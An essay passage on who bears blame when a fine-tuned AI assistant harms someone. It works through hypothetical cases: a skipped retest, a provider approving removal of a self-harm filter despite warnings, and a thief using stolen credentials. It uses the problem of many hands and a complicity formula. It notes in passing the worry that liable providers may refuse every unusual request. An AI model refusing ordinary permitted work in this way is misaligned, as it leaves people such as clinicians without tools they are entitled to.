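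Thompson calls this the problem of many hands and proposes a remedy. After a failure, investigators should identify individual mistakes, then work out which parts of the organisation's structure made the failure possible. The organisation should appoint particular people to watch for such defects and correct them, so that if the failure happens again, everyone will know who had the duty to prevent it. These overseers must be independent enough to object and know the organisation well enough to spot trouble. The two requirements conflict because the people who know most about a project usually depend on colleagues who want it to succeed.

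The insurer could give one named person the power to stop any release that combines a new model with a new filter. That person shouldn't report to the manager who set the launch date. Microsoft would name someone to receive their questions and supply its test results.

Widder and Nafus found that such work easily goes undone when no one is responsible for it. One participant said that responsible AI was not part of the work his superiors had told him to worry about. But they doubt that longer checklists will help if each person has to predict every possible misuse. They prefer "located accountability", an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, which starts from what each person can know and their working relationships. A Microsoft engineer who has spoken to the insurer's claims staff is more likely to think of the question about painkillers than one who has only filled in a form.

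However, assigning duties can't replace blame for what people have already done. If it could, a company could respond to every injury by appointing a new overseer. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for recommending changes to government agencies but declining to judge the individuals who had made the key decisions.

### If the insurer skipped retesting

Suppose the contract required the insurer to retest the fine-tuned model with its final filters, and a manager skipped the test to meet the launch date. Microsoft had warned that its own check did not replace the buyer's. There would be a very strong case against the insurer, and also a case against the manager personally.

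The reruns also show whether the missing test mattered. If the assistant gave a dangerous answer 30% of the time, a set of ten independent questions about doses would have exposed the problem with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Skipping the test was then almost certainly a cause of the poisoning. If the rate was 1%, the same ten questions would have revealed the problem about 10% of the time. The manager failed in his role either way, but at the 1% rate the boy would probably have been poisoned even if the manager had run the test.

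Microsoft, as the provider, is hard to blame here unless it had promised to run that test or knew of a specific danger and kept quiet. The case doesn't fit the description of a responsibility gap either, because the contract had already assigned the duty to someone. The insurer may still need a better structure, such as one that prevents a manager from releasing a model without a signed test report.

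### If the provider approved the change despite a warning

Now suppose the insurer asked Microsoft for the required approval to turn off the self-harm filter for the policyholder assistant. Microsoft's tests had shown that the fine-tuned model often gave dangerous doses and that the filter blocked most of those answers. An employee approved the request anyway, to keep the customer, and did not pass on the test results.

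Microsoft knew about the danger, could have refused the change and had a financial reason not to refuse. It can't fairly reply that the insurer chose the change, because the insurer didn't know the most important fact. The insurer is still responsible if it did no testing of its own, but Microsoft deserves more of the blame. If Microsoft had shared its results and the insurer had gone ahead anyway, both would have knowingly exposed policyholders to the danger, and they would be much closer to what Lepora and Goodin call co-principals.

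Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have caused the harm anyway. The employee might offer a version of it by arguing that the insurer would otherwise have moved to an unfiltered open-weight model. If this excuse worked for Microsoft, it would work for the next supplier too, and nobody would be responsible for a harm that somebody plainly caused. Thompson counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient cause. The risk that the insurer would switch may be a good reason to offer it a safer alternative, but it doesn't excuse hiding a test result.

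### If a thief used the insurer's credentials

In the third version, a thief finds the insurer's access key and uses the fine-tuned model, which writes in the insurer's style, to produce letters that trick policyholders into sending money. The provider's logs show only the insurer's account, so investigators who relied on them alone would wrongly accuse the insurer.

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to produce illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Its investigators found that criminals had collected the keys from public websites. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the criminals, a group it calls Storm-2139, altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful images. The customers had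 not made these changes.

The thief is the main wrongdoer, so the buyer and the provider can at most be complicit. In Reagle's summary, Lepora and Goodin measure a contributor's blame as

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

where *R* is how far the contributor acted voluntarily and knowingly, *B* how bad the main wrong was, *C* how much the contributor added to it and *S* how far it shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The insurer did not want the fraud, so *S* is 0. Suppose *B* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.5. If a skilled thief broke into a well-protected system, *R* might be 0.1 and the insurer's blame 0.04. If the insurer had left its key on a public web page and ignored two alerts, *R* might be 0.7 and its blame 0.28, seven times as much. Nobody can measure these things to a decimal place, but the formula makes clear that a company can deserve blame for a crime it never wanted.

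The provider's share of responsibility depends on what it could see. If it noticed letters asking for bank details and left the account open for a month, it had a chance to stop the thief. If only the insurer received the alerts under its retention terms, most of the duty to respond had moved to the insurer. Rerunning the original model could show whether the fine-tuning made the letters more convincing, but only login records and network addresses could help identify the thief.

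### Whether shared responsibility dilutes blame

Holding both companies responsible doesn't halve the blame each one bears. If two nurses each fail to check a patient's allergy, the second nurse's failure doesn't make the first one's any smaller. Some people object that each company will feel half as guilty and do half as much, but this treats blame as a fixed amount, like the compensation, which the family can collect only once. The reruns also showed that undoing either the fine-tuning or the filter change would probably have prevented the poisoning.

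The objection has more force in practice. Thompson accepts that when everyone is responsible, probably no one will act. He also admits that a large organisation can do more damage than its members' individual mistakes would seem to justify. His answer is to describe the failure precisely. Instead of writing "The AI supply chain failed", which blames nobody, an investigator could write "The manager released the assistant on 3 March without the required test, and the provider's reviewer withheld a failed result". This identifies two failures, and neither person can use the other as an excuse.

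### Whether blaming providers would deny people useful tools

A provider that has to answer for every harmful output may refuse every unusual request. Psychiatrists could then lose a tool for writing notes because an insurer was careless. One person Widder and Nafus interviewed feared that ethical limits would stop progress across many industries. Another said that raising ethics with every customer would create a bottleneck for a company that was already losing customers.

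Investigators can hold a provider responsible without blaming it for every bad result. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their 2013 book, explains that they see complicity as a matter of degree and sometimes as the best choice available. Someone who contributes to a wrong "has a case to answer", but may have a good answer. A provider that loosened a filter for psychiatrists could answer that it had verified the users, tested the model, disclosed the remaining risk and watched for misuse. If a patient was still harmed, investigators might reasonably find that the provider had done nothing wrong.

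Under this standard, checking a small clinic may take nearly as much work as checking a large insurer, for much less revenue, so a cautious provider has a reason to approve only its largest customers. The provider could reduce the work by testing one configuration for psychiatric notes and offering it to every clinic whose staff it can verify.
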